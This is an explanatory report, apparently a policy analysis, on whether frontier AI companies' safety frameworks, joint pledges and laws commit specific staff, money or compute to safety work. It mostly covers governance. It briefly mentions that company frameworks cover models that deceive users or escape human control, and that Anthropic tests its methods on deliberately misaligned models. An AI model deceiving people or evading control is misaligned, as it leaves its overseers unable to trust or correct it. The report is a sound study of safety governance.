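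Anthropic replaced part of the old promise with duties to explain its decisions. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and say whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company that also receives the reports, must explicitly approve the report. These duties do not oblige the company to stop, but they could make a bad decision more embarrassing, and employees who see the fuller version of a report could object.

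According to thezvi's summary, Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, supports a version of this argument. GovAI thinks it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice, but adds that the net effect depends on how Anthropic implements the changes and how other companies react. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge is a good example of a commitment that a company did not follow in practice.

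The argument's weakness is that Anthropic changed its policy before the old promise had faced its hardest test. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is difficult, and a company that revises its promise as that point approaches gives outsiders little reason to rely on the next one. Still, a pause by only one company might achieve little, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's competitors would have paused too.

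Amodei's best evidence that Anthropic will still make sacrifices for safety is its handling of Mythos, a class of models with strong hacking abilities. In his reply to Calvin, which thezvi reproduces, he wrote that Anthropic had these models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, after building stronger safeguards. Until then it offered them only to a limited set of partners, mainly for defending computer systems. He estimated that the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

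If that estimate is right, the delay was a considerable sacrifice. But none of the capability thresholds in version 3 covers cyberattacks, so the policy does not seem to have required the delay. The delay shows what Anthropic's leaders chose to do in 2026, when they had a lead, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do without one.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3 requires Anthropic to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. The company hopes that public goals will act as a "forcing function" for work that is otherwise hard to prioritise and resource. Such work needs several departments to cooperate, and it can conflict with commercial priorities. The usual argument for a fixed budget is similar, but Anthropic set deadlines instead.

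The table covers the goals in the roadmap that Anthropic published in May 2026 and the changes the company had made by October 19. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, and a bug bounty pays outsiders to find them.

| Area | Goal | Target date | What counts as success | Position on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | "Moonshot" research projects | September 30, 2026 | A mock secure research environment and a way to verify that a model's outputs are genuine | "Broadly achieved" |
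| Security | Improvements across many areas | July 1, 2027 | A "strong majority" of a list of key improvements | Open |
| Safeguards | Better red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | Outperforming the bug bounty's participants | Completed early |
| Safeguards | Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | Effective investigations with little or no human involvement | Open |
| Several areas | "Eyes on everything" inside the company | January 1, 2027 | Central records of all critical AI development, with AI checking them for problems | Open |
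| Alignment | Upholding Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Oversight of training data and regular alignment assessments | Retired |
| Policy | A roadmap for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Publishing proposals | Completed |
| Policy | A proposal on outside evaluators working inside AI companies | December 15, 2026 | Publishing the proposal | Open |
| Policy | A framework on the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | Publishing a proposal, or an explanation of why not | Open |

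The red-teaming goal had the clearest test. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with people who had spent weeks or months trying to get past the company's safeguards against biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of safeguards, the automated system did better in 23 of 24 pairings and tied in the other, taking 24 to 48 hours. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but the result is specific enough for an outside evaluator to repeat.

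Other goals leave more to judgement. Anthropic can count how many of its planned security improvements it has made, but "strong majority" could mean 60 or 90 percent, and the improvements may differ greatly in difficulty. The goal on investigating attacks gives no error rate for the automated system. Anthropic could meet the goal on the pace of AI development by explaining why it decided not to publish a proposal.

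The moonshot projects show how much freedom Anthropic has when it grades itself. For the mock research environment, it built prototypes in which it ran its normal work under extreme security and measured how much productivity it lost. It put little effort into matching physical security, "in favor of other work", but still judged that it had broadly achieved the goal. For the other project, it built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of model weights. Both projects may be valuable, but an outside grader might have marked the first incomplete.

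Anthropic discussed resources most clearly when it postponed a deadline. It originally planned to finish the first phase of the moonshots by May 15, 2026. Ten days before that date, it moved the deadline to September 30 so that it could put the relevant resources into the broader security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. That is a sensible reason, and a fixed budget for the moonshots would have made the switch harder. But Anthropic did not say how many people or how much compute it had moved, or why it could not have given security enough resources for both.

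Alignment has the weakest goals in the roadmap, although it is the area with the most open-ended research. The retired goal concerned Claude's constitution, which describes the character and principles Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic did much of what it had planned, including keeping the public constitution up to date, assessing models against it and using interpretability in those assessments. It also tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. Checks on a representative sample of training data found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running them routinely.

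The remaining rule is that Anthropic will update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a newer version. This promise is measurable, but it only covers publishing a document and requires almost no research. Anthropic has said it is reflecting on which alignment goals would be most effective. The goal of monitoring all internal development should also help with alignment, because it includes watching for bad behaviour by AI systems. But monitoring is not alignment research, for which the roadmap had no dated goal on October 19.

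Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" against which it will grade its progress. It does commit to keeping a roadmap, reporting whether it meets the goals and setting new ones when it does. It also says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. Employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive an unredacted version of the roadmap, so they can compare the public grades with the full goals.

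Outsiders can follow the roadmap more easily than they could follow OpenAI's pledge. By October its public log had twelve entries and showed that Anthropic had moved one deadline and retired one goal. But the log covers only the goals. Anthropic could halve the compute for alignment research and still meet every dated goal in the roadmap, and it would not have to report the cut in the log.

### Documents for California and for investors

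Anthropic keeps its legal obligations separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to a footnote in the policy, the company uses "separate compliance frameworks" to address laws, such as California's SB 53, that define catastrophic risk with specific thresholds. The separation makes some sense, because the policy uses "catastrophic risk" more loosely than a statute can, and Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused on the measures it considers most important. As a result, a promise in the voluntary policy does not automatically become part of what Anthropic tells California it will do.

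Calvin objects that Anthropic was the first company to create a second, weaker framework of this kind, and that the framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, the company's own use of its models. Amodei defends the framework, like version 3, as necessary for flexibility. Calvin's objection matters because frontier companies increasingly use their best models for their own research before anyone outside can. The voluntary policy covers some of this use by requiring Anthropic to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed. If Calvin is right about the compliance framework, that protection depends mainly on a document that Anthropic can rewrite with its board's approval, as it did in February 2026.

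Investors also had an interest in the safety budget, but the draft share prospectus that The Indian Express described included no figure for it. Because Anthropic has a single pool of compute, its leaders can quickly move chips to safety work, but they can also move them back. Neither the Responsible Scaling Policy nor the roadmap sets a minimum amount of compute for safety.

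## The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set no amount or share of compute, staff or money for safety in their safety frameworks. OpenAI makes its leadership responsible for resourcing its main framework and predicts that very capable models will require large investments in safety research, but it gives no figure for either. Neither company has an estimate of security staff like the one Anthropic kept in its policy until February 2026.

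The evidence on Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft points the same way but is less complete. METR compared their policies with eight others in 2025 and found no common element about resources. But it noted that each policy is unique, so a list of common elements could omit a promise made by only one company. Meta, xAI and Microsoft have since published new versions.

### The documents of six companies

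OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of AI ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It also covers smaller disasters, starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

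Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, as well as models that could greatly accelerate AI research or escape human control. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* similarly covers three areas: chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) sorts model behaviours into types, including a tendency to deceive users and weakness against people who try to get around the safeguards.

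Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out processes that the company expects to revise significantly as the science improves. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* describes how the company will identify and manage severe risks as its models grow. Amazon has also answered questions about its security work in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

The table classifies a statement from each company about resources or general effort. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it uses the statement in each document that is closest to a resource pledge. The entries for Meta, xAI and Microsoft are general statements of approach, and these companies' frameworks may contain a more specific clause elsewhere.

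| Framework | Version date | Statement | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 15, 2025 | Leadership is responsible for "resourcing the implementation" | Commitment, with no amount |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 | The security programme uses "a risk-based approach to allocate resources effectively" | Description |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | April 17, 2026 | Stronger security "may include" "dedicated insider risk teams" | Description of a possible measure |
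| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | April 8, 2026 | Advanced AI needs an approach to safety that "scales with the technology" (from the announcement) | Description, not about resources |
| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | June 30, 2026 | The safety strategy "focuses on individual model behaviors" | Description, not about resources |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Amazon is "continuing to invest in external security research" (from its OECD answers) | Description, with no amount |
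| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | The framework rests on "full-stack security" | Description, not about resources |

Meta's statement comes from *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the new framework. Amazon was more specific in its answers to the OECD, listing bug bounties, academic research and programmes for reporting security flaws. But Amazon could halve this spending next year and still truthfully say that it was continuing to invest.

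### OpenAI's duty to resource its framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, to provide the resources to carry it out, including for extra work on safeguards where necessary. This is a real commitment because it makes a particular person responsible, but a breach would be very hard to show. If the safeguards team asked for 1,000 chips and got 100, leadership could reasonably claim to have provided resources for the work.

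OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company, which can recommend longer-term investments that upcoming models will probably need. This gives safety staff a more formal route to resources than the Superalignment team had when it asked for extra chips between quarterly budgets. But the group cannot require these investments, because leadership makes the final decisions and can act without the group's participation. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms.

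OpenAI's board can reverse leadership's decisions, so it could in principle order more compute for safety, but it would first have to learn of any shortage. Employees may ask for a summary of test results and of the group's recommendations on capability levels and safeguards. The framework gives them no similar right to see the group's recommendations on investment. OpenAI's promises of public disclosure also cover tests, safeguards and the reasons for releasing a model, but do not mention the resources behind them.

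The closest thing to a staffing rule in OpenAI's framework is a requirement for "24x7 on-call staff" to respond to security incidents, listed among its security practices for highly capable models. An auditor could easily check this, but it doesn't set the size of the team, and a handful of people taking turns could provide the cover.

### Investments before the danger arrives

OpenAI has two thresholds for AI self-improvement, the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. A model reaches the High threshold when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024.

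The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be an AI research scientist better than any human. Another would be models improving by a generation in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

OpenAI expects to need "large-scale safety research, operations, and security investments" by the Critical threshold, and says it must already have made significant progress on them by the High threshold. This timing is sensible, since alignment research can take years.

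But OpenAI's list of requirements for the High threshold contains only a set of security controls and no safety research. OpenAI could therefore reach the threshold with good security and very little progress in alignment, and still meet every listed requirement. The company has recognised the need for early investment but has not made that investment a condition of anything.

OpenAI could have tied safety research's share of compute to the thresholds it had already defined. To use invented figures, it could have promised safety research 10 percent of its research compute once a model reached the High threshold, and 20 percent before any model reached the Critical one. This would answer a common objection to a fixed share, that the right amount changes as models become more dangerous. The promise would still need a definition of safety research and someone to check the accounts.

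Version 2 has a much stronger requirement for Critical thresholds, at which OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had not specified them when it published that version in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold.

That rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused much of its work on Astra but let some training and testing continue under its strictest security. In the preceding weeks, it had been defining and starting to introduce stronger security requirements for its research systems. OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and that the methods this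 called for would need "sustained investment" in security, monitoring and alignment research, but it did not say how much.

OpenAI was thus still working out its protections when it had a model that might need them. A fixed budget from 2025 would have shown whether OpenAI had been making the early investments its framework called for, though it might not have produced the protections in time, since some of the problems are hard and the company's models improved quickly. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI says it wants structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before it continues any frontier training run in which models learn by trial and error. It is working on a framework to codify this.

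### Google DeepMind's security levels and testing effort

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of its critical thresholds. The levels come from a scale by RAND, an American research organisation, for protecting model weights:

- Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups that do not belong to a state. Google DeepMind recommends it for models that could add severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation.
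- Level 3 may add measures to stop any one person from gaining access alone. It is the recommended level once AI has substantially accelerated AI progress.
- Level 4 may add further isolation of the weights and stronger data centre security. It is for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost as the team.

Google DeepMind says Level 2+ "may include" a dedicated insider risk team, among other measures. It does not promise to have such a team at that level, and a two-person team would fit the description.

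In its framework, Google DeepMind acknowledges that a well-resourced state might want to steal a model that is very good at hacking, but considers security above Level 2+ probably unwarranted for such a model. It reasons that automated defences and changes in society could limit the damage from a theft, and that higher security would bring "costs to innovation". The effect on innovation is reasonable to consider, because strict security does slow researchers down. But Google DeepMind doesn't estimate the lost productivity or the expected damage from a theft, so readers cannot tell how close the decision was.

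Google DeepMind acknowledges that other people may put "significantly more effort" into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing the risk. If its testers spend 200 hours trying to get a model to help with a weapon, for example, and a determined group later spends 5,000, the group may find abilities that the testers missed. Google DeepMind therefore tests conservatively, setting alert thresholds somewhat below the critical ones so that a model triggers a closer look before it becomes dangerous.

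A safety margin makes sense here because no company can match the effort of everyone who might misuse its model, but the size of the margin should depend on how hard the testers tried. If they spent 200 hours, the company needs a much wider margin than if they spent 4,000. Google DeepMind says only that it seeks to use "appropriate" amounts of inference compute (the compute a model uses while answering), along with other ways to strengthen the model during tests. Figures for staff time and compute would help outsiders interpret the test results, even if those figures were useless as a measure of safety in general.

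Google DeepMind makes an exception for tests of a model's ability to do AI research. It does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into that research than it does, so it may use its own rate of progress as evidence. The company is therefore willing to compare its effort on capability research with that of others, though it publishes no figures for that either.

### Numbers for models, harms and deadlines

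These companies use numbers elsewhere in their frameworks. OpenAI defines a severe harm in terms of deaths and dollars, and a Critical model in terms of a fraction of past development time. Before it tests a model, it also chooses scores that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sets out "quantitative thresholds, metrics" for its risks.

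Deadlines are common too. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI must decide every six months whether to update the risk reports on its most capable models, and must publish material changes to the framework within 30 days. OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise to review their frameworks at least once a year.

Some of these numbers trigger a review rather than an automatic decision. When a model gets a high test score, OpenAI must look more closely and make a "holistic judgment", based on all the evidence, about whether the model is above a threshold. A minimum budget could work the same way, with a shortfall requiring an explanation to the board rather than an immediate halt.

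The companies have not explained why they quantify risks but not resources. One likely reason is that a threshold requires little of a company until a model approaches it, whereas a compute budget for safety takes chips from other teams from the first day. Another is that a company can test a model against a threshold without deciding which researchers count as safety staff. A company could still publish the size of a clearly defined group, such as the people who test models for dangerous abilities before release.

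### What outside reviewers look for

Of METR's common elements, accountability is the closest to a commitment on resources. It covers internal and external oversight to encourage a company to carry out its policy properly. Such oversight could reveal that a safety team is too small, but a company can include accountability in its policy without disclosing the team's size.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies on a broader range of work. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of the six domains, citing its relatively strong transparency, safety framework, technical research and governance. OpenAI ranked first in the remaining domain, risk assessment, because it had a broader set of tests and worked with a wider variety of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth to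 fourth place, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades.

These grades reflect resources indirectly, since a company needs staff and compute to run a broad set of tests or publish good research. They are a poor guide to whether those resources will last. Anthropic earned the top grade without promising any minimum of staff or compute for safety, and a good record in 2026 would not prevent it from moving its safety researchers to other work in 2027. Publishing a framework also does not guarantee a good grade, as xAI received a failing grade about half a year after it published the December 2025 version of its framework.

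Reviews of the individual frameworks have focused on how much they leave to the company's judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early response to version 2 of the framework, praised its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not state how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

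*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomed the higher security standard but called the new one-paragraph governance section "thin". In that section, Google DeepMind says it has clearly allocated responsibilities for managing risk across the organisation, but it names no person or committee and does not mention budgets. OpenAI's framework is better in this respect because an employee who thinks the safeguards lack resources at least knows who is responsible.

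### The case for leaving budgets open

The usual defence of these frameworks is that a company should promise a level of protection and remain free to decide how to achieve it. Google DeepMind makes a version of this argument about security. It follows the goals of RAND's security levels but does not commit to the specific measures RAND lists for each. It cites RAND's warning that the measures should inform security teams' decisions, not replace them. Google DeepMind also points out that it cannot always anticipate which protections will suit models beyond the current frontier.

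Similarly, Microsoft writes its framework around processes so that it can apply better tests and protections as they mature. Both companies are writing about methods, but the argument applies at least as well to money, because a company that doesn't yet know which protections a future model will need can hardly know what they will cost. Anthropic's caution about using compute as a measure of safety effort supports the same conclusion.

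This is a good argument against judging safety by spending alone. It is a much weaker reason to publish no figures, because it holds only if the company has promised a result that outsiders can check. Google DeepMind promises to reduce risk to an "acceptable level", and its own governance bodies decide what is acceptable. It can also accept security below the recommended level if it judges the existing protection adequate. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its leadership decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

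Outsiders therefore have neither a precise result nor a fixed share of compute or staff to check. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the same test results show an acceptable risk, but once they had agreed on what to count, they would agree that 9 percent falls short of a 10 percent commitment.

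## What joint pledges and laws require on resources

Frontier AI companies have signed several joint safety pledges with governments since 2023, and the European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI. None of the main pledges or laws sets an amount or share of compute, staff or money for safety. At most, they call for "sufficient" or "appropriate" resources. The European Union goes furthest. Its code of practice lists compute among the resources a company must provide and gives a regulator some means of checking.

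### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, the same month OpenAI announced its 20 percent pledge. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

Unlike OpenAI's pledge, the White House's joint text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), does not set a fixed share of resources for safety. Companies promise to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased model weights. They also commit "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which deal with misuse of a company's products, and to "advancing AI safety research". The text sets no minimum for any of these commitments, so a company could claim to have met any of them with only five employees.

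The security commitment requires a company's programme for detecting insider threats to be "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". An auditor could check this without working out how much the company should spend. If a company had ten investigators guarding its chip designs and one guarding its model weights, it would have to explain the difference. A similar rule for research could require a company to give safety researchers the same quality of chips as capability researchers, which would have addressed the Superalignment team's complaint about old hardware.

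### How sixteen companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the 16 companies had kept their promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. A company passed an indicator only if its own public documents showed it had done what was required, so a company with excellent but secret security would fail.

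The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent according to the paper's abstract and 23 percent according to its results. The figures differ because Palantir scored zero in one count and full marks in the other. On either count, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft passed two of the three security indicators, Google and Amazon passed one, and ten companies passed none. Some of these zeros mean little, because the commitment made no sense for companies that mostly don't develop models. Companies may also have good reasons to keep their security practices private, though the higher scorers did publish some information.

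Twelve of the 16 companies passed the indicator on safety research, but the indicator doesn't measure how much research a company did. Amazon passed because it had built and shared tools for safeguards and safety testing, and Anthropic because it had described a research programme on supervising models and understanding how they work. OpenAI also passed, and would have received the same single point whether its Superalignment team had 20 percent of the promised compute or 1 percent.

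Only the indicator on trust and safety teams dealt directly with resources. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, and the reasons Wang and colleagues give concern authority. Both companies had made safety assessments part of their launch preparations and had authorised their teams to block malicious users. OpenAI failed, even though it had told senators a few months before the cut-off that it was upholding its 20 percent pledge. That pledge was for safety research, so it might not have counted as evidence about a trust and safety team.

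Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. They ask, for example, how much red-teaming the White House wanted. The commitment to "invest" in security also leaves the amount unclear.

### "Sufficient resources" at Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. They also promised to assign "sufficient resources" to carrying out their commitments, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

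What is sufficient depends on how much a company has decided to do. A company that tests for one danger once a year needs far fewer people than one that tests for six dangers every month, and both could truthfully call their resources sufficient. The pledge therefore requires a company to fund its plan, but the plan need not be ambitious. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has used the same two words since 2024.

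Some companies did not keep even the part of the Seoul pledge that was easiest to check, which was to publish a framework. METR counted 12 companies that had published frameworks by December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not.

### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to fulfil them. The Code is voluntary, so a company may fulfil its duties another way.

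The Code's safety chapter covers "systemic" risks, which include large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and the loss of human control over a model. Measure 8.2 requires a company's management bodies to oversee how resources are allocated to the people responsible for managing these risks. The resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models" and include staff, money, access to information and "computational resources".

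The Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk. That definition would make it hard for a company to defend a budget too small for this work, or for a regulator to demand more than the work requires.

The Code defines a management body as having both executive and supervisory functions, but Measure 8.2 does not specify which must oversee resources. If the executives oversee them, the people who decide how many chips go to new products will also judge whether the safety staff have enough. The Superalignment team faced this arrangement when it asked for more compute. A neighbouring measure on responsibilities partly addresses the problem. A company can satisfy that measure by having a board committee oversee risk management and assigning an executive who doesn't run research or products to monitor it.

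The Code has more detailed rules for the teams that test models. They must have "adequate compute budgets", enough to run long, parallel and repeated tests. They must also have "adequate staffing" and enough engineering support to find bugs that could make a model look less capable than it is. The Code gives only one figure for the testers' resources, a period of at least 20 business days, which it treats as appropriate for most risks and testing methods.

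The Code gives figures for the resources of attackers but not for the resources a company must put into defence. In its security planning, a company must consider outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation.

The rules for testers could be effective even without a figure. Suppose a company's testers ask for enough compute to run each test five times, and the company gives them enough for one. If that run misses a dangerous ability, a regulator could argue that the compute was inadequate, because the Code specifically mentions repeats. OpenAI's Superalignment team never had an argument like this, which doesn't require anyone to agree first on what counts as safety compute or what total to measure it against.

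Like other rules about results, this approach is much weaker for open-ended alignment research. Measure 8.2 covers the people who manage risks from the company's models, and a recital, or introductory clause, only encourages companies to advance the science of safety. A company could probably halve its research on aligning future systems and still comply if it funded its tests and safeguards properly. Yoshua Bengio, one of the experts who chaired the drafting, had earlier joined a call for companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, but the Code sets no such share.

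### What the European regulator can see

Companies that follow the Code report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The table shows what they must provide and what this information could reveal about resources.

| Document | When the company provides it | What it could reveal about resources |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, unredacted | Within five business days of approving it | Who is responsible for managing risk |
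| Report on each model | Normally by the time the model goes on the market, with later updates | The access and "other resources" given to internal and external testers |
| Records of key decisions on managing risk | When the AI Office asks | How the company decided what resources to allocate |
| Public summaries of the framework and model reports | When needed to assess or reduce risk | Possibly nothing, since the required contents do not include resources |

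The records of key decisions could be the most revealing. The Code's glossary lists the duty to allocate resources as a form of risk mitigation, and companies must keep track of their key mitigation decisions to prove they are following the Code. The AI Office could therefore ask for the minutes of a meeting at which executives rejected a request for more testers.

The AI Office can also compare companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters say they expected the chapter to cover about 5 to 15 companies. If four of them gave their testers a month and a fifth gave them a week, the fifth would have to explain why a week was enough. Over time, such comparisons could establish a normal level of effort without any legislature choosing a number.

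The routine documents don't have to include a company's total compute, so the AI Office could not use them to calculate the share that goes to safety. It may be able to ask for more information. The Commission's power to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office also needs enough experts to judge the answers. The drafters wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to grow to 200, but they set no headcount for the companies.

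### Laws that bind companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law sets no minimum for staff or compute, and does not even require "appropriate" resources for safety work. Its closest provision requires developers to describe the internal governance that ensures they carry out their frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and also sets no minimum. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

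These laws could still make a number binding if a company put one in its framework. Suppose a company's California framework promised at least 10 percent of research compute to safety research every quarter. If the share fell to 9 percent, breaking that promise would also violate state law, and California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

The penalty is small for a company of Anthropic's size. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent that much about every 45 minutes on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude. The company would probably worry more about an official finding that it had broken a safety promise.

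A legal duty to follow the framework would not have turned Anthropic's former estimate of its security staff into a minimum, because the number was worded as an estimate. Anthropic complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so California would find it much harder to enforce a minimum that appeared only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

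A company that expected to miss the 10 percent could also change its framework to lower the figure first, but it would have to publish and justify the change. That would be an improvement on OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, which the company reinterpreted in a letter to senators a year after making it. But a law of this kind gives companies a reason to leave numbers out, because a company that volunteers a minimum for compute takes on a legal risk that competitors avoid by promising nothing.

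Looser wording could become binding in the same way. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the European code and partly on SB 53, has a section called "Allocation of appropriate resources". If a company copied that duty into its California framework, the state could try to enforce a standard that its legislature did not write.

Congress could extend this approach to the whole country. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Copying the two state laws would require companies nationwide to follow their own safety frameworks but would not set a minimum for compute or staff.

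### The White House Accord of 2026

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

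IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control in the accord. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and to empower an internal team to check that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the safeguards, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord does not set an amount of staff, money or compute for any of these layers.

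The promise to empower an internal team closely resembles the 2023 promise to empower trust and safety teams, which only two of 16 companies could show they had kept by the end of 2024. The auditor and the board committee make the new version stronger, because an auditor who found three people trying to check hundreds of training runs could report this to directors without going through the executives who set the team's budget. On paper, OpenAI's board already had a safety committee with a similar role, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

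The accord does not specify how large or well equipped an internal team must be, so an auditor would have little to measure a team against. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and could use those meetings to define adequate staffing and compute.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

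The administration has also developed a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, under an executive order of June 2, 2026. The framework was still confidential on September 9, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter urging Trump to release it. The public therefore could not know whether companies had promised the government anything about staff or compute.

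## The call to spend a third of research budgets on safety

These pledges and laws don't set a share for safety, but some of the best-known scientists in AI have proposed one. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. No frontier company appears to have adopted that share. The best outside estimates put safety work at the large developers below 10%, although they measure staff, compute or publications rather than budgets.

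### The wording of the demand

The paper has 25 authors, including three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. It first appeared a week before the first international AI Safety Summit (Insurance Journal, 2023), and the journal *Science* published it in May 2024. In the *Science* version, the authors call on "major tech companies and public funders" each to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" into a list of research problems and into "ensuring AI safety and ethical use".

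The list includes overseeing models that can produce false but convincing answers, understanding what goes on inside models, testing them for dangerous abilities, reducing bias, and building defences against people who misuse AI. A company could therefore count toward the third a good deal of work that has little to do with preventing the loss of control of a very capable model.

Scientists from China and the West made a similar demand at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in October 2023. Four of the paper's authors, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the meeting, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). In the joint statement attached to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the participants asked leading developers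 for "a minimum spending commitment of one third of their AI R&D" and called on government agencies to fund academic and nonprofit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

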